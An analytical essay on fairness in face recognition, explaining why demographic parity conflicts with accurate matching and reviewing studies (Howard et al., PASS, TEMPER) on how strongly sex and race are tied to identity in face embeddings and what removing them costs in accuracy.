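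For pairs, it is better to compare the two error rates separately than to compare overall accuracy. On the same test set, Sarridis and colleagues found an accuracy of 95.9% for Caucasian pairs and 92.4% for African pairs, a difference of 3.5 points. With the FMR held at 1%, the true match rates were 91.4% and 80.1%, a difference of more than 11 points. Giving each group its own threshold can also make accuracy look more equal than it should. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports such accuracies for comparison with earlier work, but calls them overly optimistic about fairness and strongly discourages their future use. Its main results use one threshold for everyone.

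The choice of pairs also affects how informative the error rates are. When Sarridis and colleagues compared every photograph with every other one, the true match rates at an FMR of 0.5% were almost identical for men (95.6%) and women (95.5%), although the ranking scores differed. They attribute the similar match rates to the large number of non-mated pairs that were easy to tell apart.

### Verification

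For verification, parity compares match rates. *FairCal* (Salvador, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) defines the task over pairs drawn from some distribution, and a perfect matcher's match rate is the share of mated pairs in that distribution. Whether the perfect matcher satisfies parity therefore depends on how the pairs were chosen.

A natural choice is to compare every photograph in a group with every other photograph in the same group. Let the group have n people with two photographs each. Each photograph then has 2n − 1 possible partners, of which exactly one shows the same person, so the base rate is

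1 / (2n − 1)

| | Group of 10 people | Group of 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 20 | 200 |
| Pairs within the group | 190 | 19,900 |
| Mated pairs | 10 | 100 |
| Base rate | 1 in 19, or 5.3% | 1 in 199, or 0.5% |

A perfect matcher accepts 5.3% of the pairs in the smaller group and 0.5% in the larger one, a more than tenfold difference even though every decision is correct. Lowering the smaller group's rate to equal the larger group's would require rejecting nine of the smaller group's ten mated pairs, leaving one match among 190 pairs. Raising the larger group's rate instead would require accepting about 947 pairs of photographs that show different people.

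The number of photographs per person has a similar effect. If each of n people has m photographs, the base rate is (m − 1)/(mn − 1). Two groups of 100 people, one with two photographs each and the other with ten, have base rates of 0.5% and 0.9%. Such differences can easily arise by accident. In a collection of press photographs, for example, one group might contain more famous people.

The discrepancy can disappear entirely if we count comparisons differently, even with the same people, photographs and matcher. If we pool the photographs of the 10 people and the 100 people, we can compare each of the 220 photographs with the other 219 and assign each comparison to the group of the person being searched for. Every photograph has exactly one mated partner, so the base rate is 1 in 219 for both groups and the perfect matcher satisfies parity.

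The pooled comparison includes pairs with one person from each group. If everyone belongs to exactly one group, these pairs are never mated. Salvador and colleagues use this fact in one variant of their method, which looks up the group of each face and rejects every mixed pair regardless of its similarity score. They present the variant as an ideal for comparison, not for deployment, because the group labels may be unavailable or their use may not be permitted.

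If parity also had to cover mixed pairs, the match rate would have to be equal for pairs of women, pairs of men, and pairs of one woman and one man. A matcher that makes no mistakes on mixed pairs never declares a match among them. To satisfy parity, it could never declare a match among the other pairs either, so it could not unlock anyone's phone. Similarly, De Freitas Pereira and Marcel consider it "counter-productive" to enforce equal error rates between mixed pairs and pairs from one group, because false matches are naturally less common in mixed pairs.

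### Tests with equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs

Many benchmarks avoid the problem by fixing the base rate. Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a widely used test set, has 3,000 mated and 3,000 non-mated pairs for each of four ethnic groups. Salvador and colleagues also used Balanced Faces in the Wild, which has one mated pair for every three non-mated ones, so a perfect matcher's overall match rate is 25% instead of 50%. They dropped the RFW pairs in which their software could not find a face, which left 23,541 of the 24,000. If the losses differ between groups, the base rates may no longer be exactly equal.

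On a balanced test, parity doesn't conflict with perfection. It tells an evaluator little, however, because errors of opposite kinds cancel. When half the pairs are mated, the match rate in a group is

½ × (1 − FNMR) + ½ × FMR = ½ + ½ × (FMR − FNMR)

where FNMR is the false non-match rate. Only the difference between the two error rates affects the result. Suppose a matcher has an FMR and an FNMR of 1% in one group and of 10% in another. With 6,000 pairs per group, it makes 60 mistakes in the first group and 600 in the second. Yet it declares exactly 3,000 matches in each, and parity holds. It would still hold if the matcher tossed a coin for every pair in the second group.

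Something close to this happens with real networks. In *Fairness Under Cover*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2024) measured demographic parity and several other criteria on RFW. The next table shows the error rates and accuracies of one of their networks, trained on equal numbers of people from the four groups. The match rates follow from the rounded error rates by the formula above.

| | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
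|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMR | 8% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| FNMR | 7% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Match rate (true share 50%) | 50.5% | 45.5% | 47% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 93.6% |

The network is least accurate for African pairs, but its match rate for them is almost exactly correct because false matches and missed matches nearly balance. It is most accurate for Caucasian pairs, yet its match rate for them is 3 points too low. An evaluator who looked only at match rates would conclude that the network performed best on African and Indian pairs.

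Parity does respond to some changes on a balanced test. Mamede and colleagues pasted masks, sunglasses and other objects over one face in each pair, and under the harsher of two schemes the largest difference in this network's match rates doubled from 5 to 10 points. They were more concerned by the accompanying rise in the equalized odds difference, and their error rates support this view. With the faces covered, the match rates for African and Asian pairs were nearly equal, at about 40% and 40.5%, but the accuracies were 72.3% and 75.4%. They also describe equalized odds as a more restricted version of parity. This is true on RFW, where equal error rates imply equal match rates because the base rates are equal, but not for groups with base rates of 1 in 19 and 1 in 199.

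On a balanced test, parity is most informative when the threshold is so strict that there are almost no false matches. The formula then reduces to ½ × (1 − FNMR), and a gap in match rates is half the gap in the FNMR. But an evaluator can then report the FNMR directly. *GANDiff FR* (2025), which tests recognizers on synthetic faces at an FMR of 0.01%, in effect does this but calls the result a "demographic parity difference". For each of three recognizers, this difference equals the gap in the true match rate (for example, 0.063 and 6.3%). At such a low FMR, the two can be equal only if every pair counted is mated, so the paper is measuring equal opportunity, the weaker form of equalized odds. *Fairness on Synthetic Visual and Thermal Mask Images* (2022) also scores face recognition by the demographic parity difference, though it reports an equalized odds difference as well.

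A balanced test can also become unbalanced when researchers subdivide it. Sarridis and colleagues split RFW by sex and age as well as ethnicity and compared each subgroup's match rate with everyone else's. They applied a rule from American employment practice that the smaller rate should be at least 80% of the larger. Four subgroups fell short: Indian women over 60, with a ratio of 0.64, and African women aged 41–50, 51–60 and over 60, with ratios of 0.78, 0.75 and 0.69. RFW balances mated and non-mated pairs within each ethnic group but not within these subgroups, and Sarridis and colleagues don't report the subgroups' mated shares. If 32% of a subgroup's pairs were mated, compared with 50% of everyone else's, a perfect matcher would also produce a ratio of 0.64.

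Some of these subgroups probably do get worse treatment. African women over 60 scored 0.48 on the paper's combined measure of differences in errors, by far the highest of any subgroup. Indian women over 60 had the lowest match-rate ratio but scored only 0.13, so judging by match rates misidentifies the worst-affected subgroup.

### Attributes that identity does not fix

The argument about identification assumed that each person has one value of the attribute. That is false or at least doubtful for some attributes, but a small change to the derivation covers them. Let g(i) now be the label that person i usually has, and let x be the share of searches in which the photograph has some other label. When an answer is correct, either the photograph has the person's usual label, so the named person's usual group equals G as before, or the search is one of those counted in x. Under parity, accuracy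 therefore can't exceed the share of the largest group plus x. If 3% of photographs have an unusual label, accuracy is at most 53% for two equally common groups and 28% for four.

Age is the clearest exception, since everyone who lives long enough passes through every age group. If a system searched for each person equally often at 25 and at 55, identity and age group would be independent, and a perfect recognizer would satisfy parity between the two ages. In practice, whether identity and age group are independent depends on the period the searches cover. Each person has a single age on any one day, so the original ceiling applies to that day's searches.

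Mated pairs can also cross from one age group to another, which is impossible for a fixed attribute. Sarridis and colleagues found such pairs much harder to match. For Indian faces, the true match rate at an FMR of 1% fell from 91.9% when both photographs were in the same age range to 52.2% when they were four ranges apart. For Caucasian faces, it fell from 94.0% to 72.2%. Their age labels came from commercial software. In a check of 50 images per group, the software placed up to 14% in the wrong range, nearly always a neighbouring one.

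Equalized odds conditioned on identity also regains some meaning for age, because the same person belongs to different age groups over time. For example, we can test whether a system recognizes Anna equally often at 25 and at 55. This is a sensible test, but it compares people with themselves, so it doesn't show whether the system works worse for today's older users than for today's younger ones.

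Whether a person has one gender label depends mostly on how records are kept. If the label comes from the person's current record, someone who has changed gender still has one value at the time of a search, and the original ceiling applies. If each photograph keeps the label from when it was taken, the person's older photographs count towards x. Even if this affected 1% of searches, it would raise a 50% ceiling only to 51%. The derivation also holds for self-described gender, because the attribute doesn't have to be visible, and it holds when there is a third category. *Designing and Generating Diverse, Equitable Face Image Datasets for Face Verification Tasks* (2025) tests male, female and non-binary faces with balanced pairs, and each face still has one label. Someone who describes their gender differently from one day to the next would be an exception.

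People often disagree about race labels. Dhar and colleagues point out that it can be hard to assign a race to multiracial faces. Disagreement among annotators makes it uncertain which group someone belongs to, but a dataset that stores one label per person still makes race a function of identity. BUPT-Balanced, a common training set, does this, with 7,000 people in each of four groups. A more detailed record, such as the share of annotators who chose each label, would also be fixed for each person, and it would create more groups and so lower the ceiling.

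Software that labels each photograph separately is less consistent. In *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025) assume that every identity has a true group and that a good classifier should give all photographs of one person the same label. One of their example groups includes being old, and the assumption fails for it if the photographs span enough years. They measure inconsistency on a scale from 0, when a person's photographs all get the same label, to 1, when the labels are spread evenly over all the options. For ethnicity on photographs from BUPT, the popular classifier FairFace scored 0.22 and one of their own classifiers scored 0.09. If each person had one usual label and one alternative, and the errors fell evenly on everyone, these scores would mean that about 9 and 3 photographs in 100, respectively,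 got the alternative label. An auditor who used FairFace's raw labels for four equal groups would then face a ceiling of about 34% instead of 25%.

The extra 9 points come from the classifier's mistakes, since nobody's ancestry changes between two photographs. For gender, Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues removed most such mistakes by taking a majority vote over all the photographs of each person. The vote also gives each person a single label, so the label again depends only on identity. In a check on 500 people, more than 99.5% of the resulting labels were correct.

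Apart from age, skin tone measured from the image departs furthest from the assumption. The measurement changes with lighting and camera, and Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues found that a published scheme with four skin-colour categories was much less consistent across photographs of the same person than the ethnicity classifiers were. This makes the share x large and the ceiling loose. If the measured tone were entirely unrelated to who was in the picture, a perfect recognizer would satisfy parity, but the groups would be well-lit and badly lit photographs rather than groups of people. Dhar and colleagues wanted to reduce bias by skin tone but found no large training set with skin-tone labels, so they used race labels, counting Caucasian and Asian people as light and African and Indian people as dark. "Skin tone" in their training data was therefore as fixed for each person as race.

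## How strongly sex and race are tied to identity in face data

Identity can be tied to sex or race logically or statistically. The tie is logical if knowing who someone is settles their sex or race, as it does whenever a dataset stores one label per person. The tie is statistical if the features a system uses to tell people apart also reveal sex or race, even for people the system has never seen. An attribute can have one tie without the other. For example, whether someone's passport number is odd or even has only a logical tie to identity, because it doesn't show in their face. Age has only a statistical tie, because a person's age changes but an embedding can still roughly reveal it.

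The arguments against demographic parity depend mostly on the logical tie. The ceiling on identification accuracy follows from it alone, and it is also why a pair of one woman and one man is never mated. The argument from unequal base rates in verification depends on neither tie, only on which photographs people compare. The statistical tie matters for the claim that a recognizer would lose accuracy if its embeddings stopped carrying information about sex or race, and it affects which strangers a recognizer confuses.

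Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) prove in *TEMPER* that no embedding can both identify people with certainty and be independent of their sex. If a person's identity determines their sex, an embedding that establishes who they are also establishes their sex, whereas an embedding independent of sex would reveal nothing about it.

From this they conclude that removing an attribute lowers verification accuracy, which is a stronger claim. A hypothetical system could turn every photograph of Anna into the same random serial number, and do likewise for everybody else. Anyone with a list of numbers and names could look up Anna's sex, but a newcomer's number would reveal nothing about the newcomer. If hiding the sex of newcomers lowers accuracy, the reason must be the statistical tie between sex and identity, and only measurement can show how strong that tie is.

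Sex and race are strongly tied to identity in face data. Öztürk and colleagues took embeddings from a network trained only to tell people apart, using a widely used open method called ArcFace, and trained classifiers to predict gender and ethnicity from them. They tested the classifiers on people who were not in the classifiers' training data, so that a classifier could not match a person to an earlier embedding and copy the label. The best classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each group) of 96.0% for gender, where guessing would give 50%, and 90.0% for four ethnic groups, where guessing would give 25%.

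Anatomy explains part of this. Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, cite measurements of young white adults in North America. Face height, the distance from the bridge of the nose to the chin, averaged 121.3 mm in men and 111.8 mm in women, with standard deviations of 6.8 and 5.2 mm. It varies enough within each sex to help tell two women or two men apart. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a cutoff at 116 mm would also correctly classify about 79% of each sex. A network that learns face height to recognize individuals therefore also learns something about sex, even if nobody intends it to.

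### Five face algorithms and one iris algorithm

*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) is the founding study of the statistical tie between race, gender and identity in commercial systems. It was funded by the US Department of Homeland Security and used images of 333 volunteers who had reported their own race and gender, most of them Black or White. At a 2018 test event, 11 commercial camera systems took 3,324 photographs of their faces, and 5 iris systems took 1,414 images of their left eyes. Five face algorithms and one iris algorithm, all on sale in 2019, compared these with 1,205 face images and 1,083 iris images of the same people from earlier years, producing about 21.6 million similarity scores.

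The iris algorithm served as a control. Iris texture forms partly by chance during development and differs even between a person's two eyes, so there was little reason to expect strangers of the same sex and race to have similar irises.

They first looked at non-mated scores. False matches come from the highest of these, so for each volunteer they found the score that only 1% of comparisons with strangers exceeded. They did this separately for strangers who shared the volunteer's gender and race, only one of the two, or neither. All five face algorithms gave higher scores to strangers who shared both than to strangers who shared neither. The iris algorithm didn't show this effect, which Howard and colleagues call broad homogeneity.

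Broad homogeneity differs from the more familiar finding that false match rates (FMRs) vary between groups, which the conference slides *Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) call "specific homogeneity". An algorithm could confuse two Black women exactly as often as two White men, and so have no specific homogeneity between those groups, but still have broad homogeneity because it confuses people within each group far more often than people from different groups.

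An annex to NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2019) shows broad homogeneity on a much larger scale. NIST made about 195 billion comparisons between portraits of 696,288 people, taken in immigration offices against a white background. It kept each algorithm's threshold fixed and changed only which strangers people were compared with. For the algorithm 3divi_003, the FMR rose for people from all 24 countries tested, by a factor of 11 to 69, when they were compared with strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth instead of random strangers. Poor photographs can't explain much of this, since the portraits were all high quality.

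### How much of the scores sex and race explain

Because every company uses its own scale for scores, Howard and colleagues needed a way to compare the strength of the effect across algorithms. For each algorithm, they made a 333-by-333 table. Each cell held the average score between two volunteers, except on the diagonal, where it held a volunteer's average score against their own other images. They then used principal component analysis, which breaks the variation in a table into separate patterns, called components. The first component accounts for as much of the variation as any single pattern can, the second for as much of the remainder as possible, and so on.

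Each component gives every volunteer a position on a line. If an algorithm judged similarity only by the width of the nose, the first component would arrange the volunteers by nose width. Nobody outside the companies knows which features the algorithms really use, but one can check whether people of the same gender and race sit close together on the line. For each component k, the clustering index is

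C_k = 1 − (variation within groups) / (total variation)

The index is 0 if people vary as much within their groups as overall, and 1 if everyone in a group has the same position. (The preprint's formula leaves out the "1 −", but its description requires it.) Averaging the index over all components, weighted by each component's share of the variation, gives the share of the score variation that gender and race explain.

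| | Five face algorithms | Iris algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of score variation explained by gender and race | 10% on average (6% to 14%) | under 2% |
| Components with significant clustering, out of 333 | 14 on average | 1 |
| Significant clustering in the first two components | yes, in all five | no |

To judge significance, they shuffled the volunteers into random groups 500 times and counted a component as clustered only if its index was higher than in 99% of the shuffles. About 3 of 333 components would pass by chance, so the iris result is what we would expect from an algorithm that ignores gender and race. In every face algorithm, the first two components clustered, and they accounted for 12% to 27% of the variation.

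Gender and race explain only 10% of the variation in scores, yet a classifier can predict gender from embeddings with 96% accuracy. Both can be true because many weak clues can add up to a strong one. In the measurements that Pangelinan and colleagues cite, the distance between the outer corners of the eyes averaged 89.4 mm in men and 86.8 mm in women, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 4.0 mm. In a population with equal numbers of each, sex explains about 10% of the variation in this distance, and guessing sex from it would be right only about 63% of the time. With 25 independent measurements, each as informative as this one, the guess would be right about 96% of the time, and an ArcFace embedding contains 512 numbers.

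In real embeddings, much of the information about gender can be in combinations of numbers that a weighted sum misses. On the embeddings that Öztürk and colleagues tested, a logistic regression, which can only use a weighted sum of the numbers, predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 65.1%. A neural network with several layers reached 95.8%. Principal component analysis also uses only weighted sums, and the clustering index measures only differences between group averages, so the 10% figure may understate how much the face algorithms' scores depended on gender and race.

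Skin colour doesn't seem to be the main reason race is tied to identity in face data. Pangelinan and colleagues describe an experiment on mugshots of African American men that compared pairs of strangers whose similarity scores were high enough to risk a false match with pairs from the middle of the range. Three viewers rated each man's skin tone on a six-point scale, and the ratings were distributed almost identically in the two sets. A repeat with colour-corrected images and six viewers gave the same result. This is evidence that dark skin in itself doesn't make strangers score as more alike, but it doesn't test whether two men with similar skin tones score higher than two with different ones.

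### What happened without the clustered components

Howard and colleagues then rebuilt each table of scores without the clustered components. The scores for pairs of strangers who shared gender and race moved closer to the scores for pairs who shared neither. Mated and non-mated scores also moved closer together, so the algorithms became somewhat worse at telling people apart.

They measured the separation by d-prime, the difference between the average mated and non-mated scores divided by a measure of their spread. Before the removal, d-prime was between 6.90 and 18.17 for the five face algorithms. The preprint gives the new range as "5.22 to 2.70", which must be a misprint, because the numbers run from high to low and don't overlap the old range, although the accompanying sentence says the two ranges largely overlap. The slides report that the best face algorithm had a higher d-prime after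 the removal than any of the others had before it, so its new value must have been above 6.90. The loss of separation was evidently tolerable for that algorithm, but the size of the drop for the others is unclear.

The experiment may exaggerate the loss of accuracy. The clustered components accounted for about 38% of the variation in scores, while gender and race explained only 10%. So at least 28 of those 38 percentage points were differences among people of the same gender and race, which a recognizer needs to tell them apart. A more precise method might have kept those differences.

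Other features of the experiment make the loss of accuracy look too small. Each cell in the face tables was an average of 72 scores, which removes most of the noise from lighting, pose and expression. A border gate has to decide from one comparison, where same-person and different-person scores are much less separated. The table also contained only 333 people, too few to show what would happen at an FMR of one in a million. Most importantly, Howard and colleagues edited a finished table of scores rather than an algorithm. They chose which components to delete using the same 333 people on whom they measured the result, and their slides list finding the corresponding features inside an algorithm as future work.

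### Whether a matcher has to use sex and race

Howard and colleagues concluded, optimistically, that most of what the face algorithms used to tell people apart had nothing to do with gender or race. Components with no significant clustering accounted for 62% of the variation in the algorithms' scores. Iris recognition shows that a matcher can do without features tied to gender or race. Images of the eye region contain many clues to both, such as makeup and eye shape, and people and software can read them. The iris algorithm doesn't use them because it encodes only the texture of the iris. On this view, developers choose whether face recognition depends on gender and race, and Howard and colleagues urge companies to build "demographically-blind" algorithms. They also warn that gender and race might enter iris recognition if its developers switch to deep neural networks, which learn their own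 features.

This is a good objection to the claim that a face recognizer must depend on sex and race as heavily as current ones do, but the comparison with irises has limits. Chance produces much of the pattern in an iris, while the growth that determines a face's height and nose width also makes faces differ by sex and ancestry. On its current page about demographic effects, NIST attributes false matches primarily to anatomical similarity between faces, which causes them even in pristine images. It adds that some groups' higher rates can come from having too few members in the training data, which developers can change. Experiments on working systems are needed to measure how much accuracy a face recognizer loses when sex or ethnicity is removed from its embeddings.

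Howard and colleagues' percentages are for algorithms from 2019, but the tie has persisted as accuracy has improved. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* tested eight recognizers, including a commercial one in forensic use, on images of 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. It compared strangers only within the same ancestry and gender, so it can't show broad homogeneity, but it found that the recognizers gave strangers higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. Ancestry shifted these non-mated scores by 0.42 standard deviations, and by 0.35 after correction for image quality, gender, age and features such as glasses and beards. Some of this shift came from the image generator, which tended to make West African faces too similar, but the groups ranked in a similar order on real faces. The newest recognizer was the most accurate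 on simulated security camera stills, but on video its evidence ratings differed more between groups than those of any other system.

Even if developers managed to build a face recognizer as blind to sex and race as the iris algorithm, the logical tie between these traits and identity would remain, because identifying someone as Anna would still imply that she is a woman. In identification, the 50% ceiling for two equally common sexes would still apply, as it does to iris recognition today.

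Making a recognizer blind to sex would barely reduce its violation of demographic parity. Suppose a large gallery has equal numbers of women and men, both are searched for equally often, and the recognizer names the right person 99% of the time. If it confuses women only with women and men only with men, it returns a woman's name in every search for a woman and in no search for a man, a parity gap of 100 percentage points. If its mistakes are unrelated to sex, half of the wrong names belong to the other sex, so it returns a woman's name in 99.5% of searches for women and 0.5% of searches for men, a gap of 99 points.

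In verification, a blind matcher accepts the same share t of mated pairs and the same share f of non-mated ones whoever is in them, so it satisfies equalized odds. As with any such system, its parity gap is the difference in base rates times (t − f). Pairs of one woman and one man have a base rate of zero, so if a share p of the pairs of women are mated, the gap between these two kinds of pairs is

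p × (t − f)

The better a blind matcher is, the further it is from parity between these kinds of pairs.

Demographic parity is thus a poor measure of what Howard and colleagues want developers to reduce. Comparing FMRs measures it directly. For a blind matcher, the 11- to 69-fold increase that NIST found when it matched strangers by sex, age and country would almost disappear. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel, who opposed requiring equal error rates for mixed and same-group pairs, would probably not want developers to aim for this. Howard and colleagues were thinking of searches in which one group makes up most of the gallery. Innocent members of that group then face a higher risk of a false match simply because they resemble more of the people on file.

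## Removing sex and ethnicity from face embeddings, and what it costs

Howard and colleagues took components tied to gender and race out of a finished table of similarity scores. Other researchers intervene earlier, on the embeddings that a system stores and compares. Their ideal is demographic parity applied to the embedding itself. With Z for the embedding and G for the group, it requires

P(Z in S | G = A) = P(Z in S | G = B), for every set S of possible embeddings

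If an embedding were exactly independent of a person's group, nobody could learn the group from it, and anything a system computed from it would be independent of the group too. In a search of a fixed gallery, that includes the name the system returns, so accuracy would again be limited to 50% for two equally common sexes. Practical methods try only to stop a classifier from predicting the sex or ethnicity of people it has never seen.

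### Privacy and fairness

One reason to remove sex and ethnicity from face embeddings is privacy. A recognition system usually keeps an embedding of every enrolled person, and thieves can steal them. *PASS* (Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) describes a thief who obtains such a database along with the network that produced it. The thief runs the network on photographs of other people whose gender is on record, trains a classifier to predict gender from the resulting embeddings, and applies it to the stolen ones. Öztürk and colleagues note that ethnic origin is a special category of personal data under European data protection law.

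Independence is a sensible goal when the purpose is concealment, even though a perfect recognizer fails it, and an operator can decide how much accuracy to give up for it. The protection is limited, though. Anyone who has a labelled embedding of the same person can find the match and copy the label. Öztürk and colleagues also cite another attack that recovered gender by comparing protected embeddings with a small labelled database protected by the same method. Removal also achieves little if whoever steals the embeddings gets the names as well.

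The other motive is fairness. If embeddings carry no trace of sex, perhaps the recognizer will work equally well for women and men. In *SensitiveNets*, Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019) pursue privacy and treat fairness as its result. Dhar and colleagues present this connection as a hypothesis and support it by comparing two networks. Their classifier predicted gender with 82.1% accuracy from ArcFace embeddings and 86.7% from those of a network called Crystalface, and ArcFace also had smaller gaps between groups at most settings. But ArcFace was the better recognizer, with a true match rate of 95.3% against 91.0% at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, and that alone could explain the smaller gaps.

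### Why exact independence must cost accuracy

Öztürk and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to prove that no embedding can both identify people with certainty and be independent of their sex. If women and men are equally common, the entropy of a person's sex, H(G), is 1 bit. H(G | Z) is the average uncertainty about sex that remains once the embedding Z is known. It would be 0 if the embedding identified people with certainty, but 1 bit if the embedding were independent of sex. The proof doesn't establish how much identification accuracy is lost when information about sex is only partly removed, which has to be measured experimentally.

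Experiments can establish a minimum for how much an embedding reveals. If a classifier is right about a share b of people, in two equally large groups, the embedding contains at least

1 + b log₂ b + (1 − b) log₂ (1 − b)

bits of information about the group. The 96.0% accuracy that Öztürk and colleagues' best classifier reached for gender on untouched ArcFace embeddings implies at least 0.76 of the possible 1 bit. An accuracy of 52.5% implies only 0.002 bits. The bound works in one direction, however. A classifier at 50% may mean that the information is gone, or that the classifier is bad at finding it.

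### Training against a classifier

PASS adds one small layer after an existing recognizer, which turns each embedding of 512 numbers into one of 256. An operator can therefore convert stored embeddings without going back to the photographs. Dhar and colleagues train the layer in four stages:

1. They train the new layer together with an identity classifier, which has to name the person from the 256 numbers.
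2. They freeze both and train several attribute classifiers (three, for gender on ArcFace) to predict gender from the same numbers.
3. They freeze the attribute classifiers and retrain the layer and the identity classifier. The quantity to minimize is the identity loss plus a weight λ times an attribute loss. The attribute loss is lowest when an attribute classifier gives each gender a probability of 50%, and only the classifier with the highest loss counts.
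4. They freeze the layer and the identity classifier, and retrain one attribute classifier to find whatever information about gender is left.

They then alternate between stages 3 and 4, retraining a different attribute classifier each time. Every 40 rounds, they retrain all the attribute classifiers from scratch.

Retraining the three classifiers one at a time helps keep gender information from moving back and forth between parts of the embedding. If all three detect gender in one part, the next round of training may move it to a second. If all three then switch to the second part, they stop detecting gender in the first, and the information can move back without penalty. When only one is retrained, the other two still detect gender in the first part. Retraining all the classifiers together left gender 81.8% predictable from ArcFace embeddings, almost the original 82.1%, while retraining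 them in turn lowered this to 73.7%.

Recognition became less accurate. Dhar and colleagues had expected this, because gender and skin tone are "entangled with identity". To weigh the loss against the gain in fairness, they define bias as the difference between men's and women's true match rates (TMRs) when both groups have the same FMR. They then compute a "bias performance coefficient":

(bias before − bias after) / bias before − (TMR before − TMR after) / TMR before

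It is positive when the gap shrinks by a larger percentage than the overall true match rate does. The next table shows the results on ArcFace embeddings. The last column is for a version that also targets race.

| | Original | PASS, gender | PASS, gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the gender classifier | 82.1% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| True match rate (gap) at FMR 1 in 100,000 | 92.9% (2.1 points) | 91.9% (1.9) | 88.1% (0.3) |
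| True match rate (gap) at FMR 1 in 10,000 | 95.3% (1.5 points) | 94.6% (2.3) | 93.4% (1.5) |
| True match rate (gap) at FMR 1 in 1,000 | 97.4% (1.3 points) | 96.2% (1.0) | 95.0% (1.7) |

Hiding gender better did not reliably shrink the gap between men and women. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the version that hides only gender widened the gap from 1.5 to 2.3 points, a coefficient of −0.54. The version that hides both attributes had the best coefficient in the table, 0.81, at an FMR of 1 in 100,000. The gap narrowed by 1.8 points in that case, but the overall true match rate fell by 4.8 points, so the system almost certainly recognized women less often than before.

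The coefficient also scores bad recognizers too high. A system that recognized nobody would have no gap and would score 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the unmodified original. A system that recognized exactly 1% of women and 1% of men would score slightly better than the original.

SensitiveNets, published two years before PASS, also trains against an attribute classifier. It passes an existing embedding through a stack of linear layers, and a separate term in the training loss keeps photographs of the same person closer together than photographs of different people. The layers are trained until the classifier puts everyone in one fixed class, such as male, with a probability of about 0.9, whereas PASS aims for an output that favors no class. Morales and colleagues keep retraining the classifier during this process so that it can detect any attribute information that remains.

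SensitiveNets and PASS both left gender highly predictable when Öztürk and colleagues retested them with stronger attackers. Gender remained at least 92% predictable at every setting of SensitiveNets, which they had to reimplement because it has no public code. With PASS, it fell no lower than 91.0% at any setting that still recognized at least 1% of mated pairs (two images of the same person). PASS probably looked better in its original tests because the attacker was weak. That attacker reached only 82.1% on unmodified ArcFace embeddings, while the best attacker in the retest reached 96.0% on unmodified embeddings from another ArcFace network.

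### The price of near-chance prediction

TEMPER, the method that Öztürk and colleagues propose, shortens the embedding with a linear map. They start with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most across faces. They then adjust the map to make a gender or ethnicity classifier as uncertain as possible. Giving everyone the same embedding would also make the classifier uncertain, so to prevent this they penalize the map for changing the similarity between two photographs of the same person.

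They compared TEMPER with ten earlier methods, training all the learned ones on the same photographs. They measured attribute leakage as the balanced accuracy of the best of four kinds of attacker, tested on people outside the attacker's training data. They counted accuracy of up to 52.5% for gender, or 27.5% for four ethnic groups, as near chance. For several methods, the table gives the highest true match rate kept while leakage was near chance, at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. The rates come from IJB-C, a benchmark of photographs and video frames of 3,531 people.

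| Method | Gender near chance | Ethnicity near chance |
|---|---|---|
| No removal (leakage 96.0% and 90.0%) | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 79.6% |
| FaRM, a method first proposed for text | 76.7% | not reached |
| PE-MIU, which shuffles blocks of the embedding | 64.7% | not reached |
| Multi-IVE, which drops the most revealing components | 15.7% | 20.8% |
| Privacy funnel | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| Shortening the embedding, without labels | 5.1% | 37.3% |

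Using TEMPER to remove gender from face embeddings raises the share of mated pairs (two images of the same person) that the system misses from about 1 in 42 to 1 in 6. Removing ethnicity raises it to 1 in 5. At a stricter false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the true match rate falls from 96.3% to 71.0% with gender removed and to 67.0% with ethnicity removed.

The privacy funnel is the most direct formulation of the trade-off. It optimizes the output to keep as much information as possible about the original embedding while revealing as little as possible about the attribute, with a weight to balance the two. At the heaviest weight that Öztürk and colleagues tried, the method gave everyone nearly the same embedding, with an average similarity of 0.995 for both mated and non-mated pairs. Gender leakage was near chance, but the true match rate was below 0.1%. Earlier work had tested the method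 only at an FMR of 1 in 10, which is far too loose for a border gate.

Most of TEMPER's loss in accuracy comes from removing the last few points of gender leakage. If an operator tolerates a leakage of 60%, the true match rate is 94.2%; at 55% it is 92.1%, and at 52.5% it drops to 82.4%. One setting that missed the 52.5% cut-off by less than a tenth of a point had a true match rate of 88.2%, so the 82.4% figure partly reflects the cut-off Öztürk and colleagues chose. The measured loss is also only that of the best method so far. If the comparison had included only the earlier methods, hiding gender would have appeared to lower the true match rate by 20.9 points instead of 15.2.

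Removing gender information mostly meant removing identity information too. Keeping only the embedding's 22 leading components, without using gender labels, lowered gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4% and the true match rate to 82.3%. Training TEMPER at the same embedding length lowered leakage only a little further, to 52.2%.

### Whether the information is really gone

A removal method that trains against a classifier often ends with that classifier performing at chance. In an early variant of TEMPER, the training classifier predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy. But when Öztürk and colleagues trained a new attacker on the finished embeddings, it reached at least 62.2% at every penalty weight they tried.

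This happened because the variant added noise to each embedding during training and penalized only what the noisy copy revealed. Training could therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the differences between embeddings until the noise hid them. But the system stores the embeddings without noise, so a new attacker can rescale them and read the small differences. The final version applies the penalty to the stored embedding.

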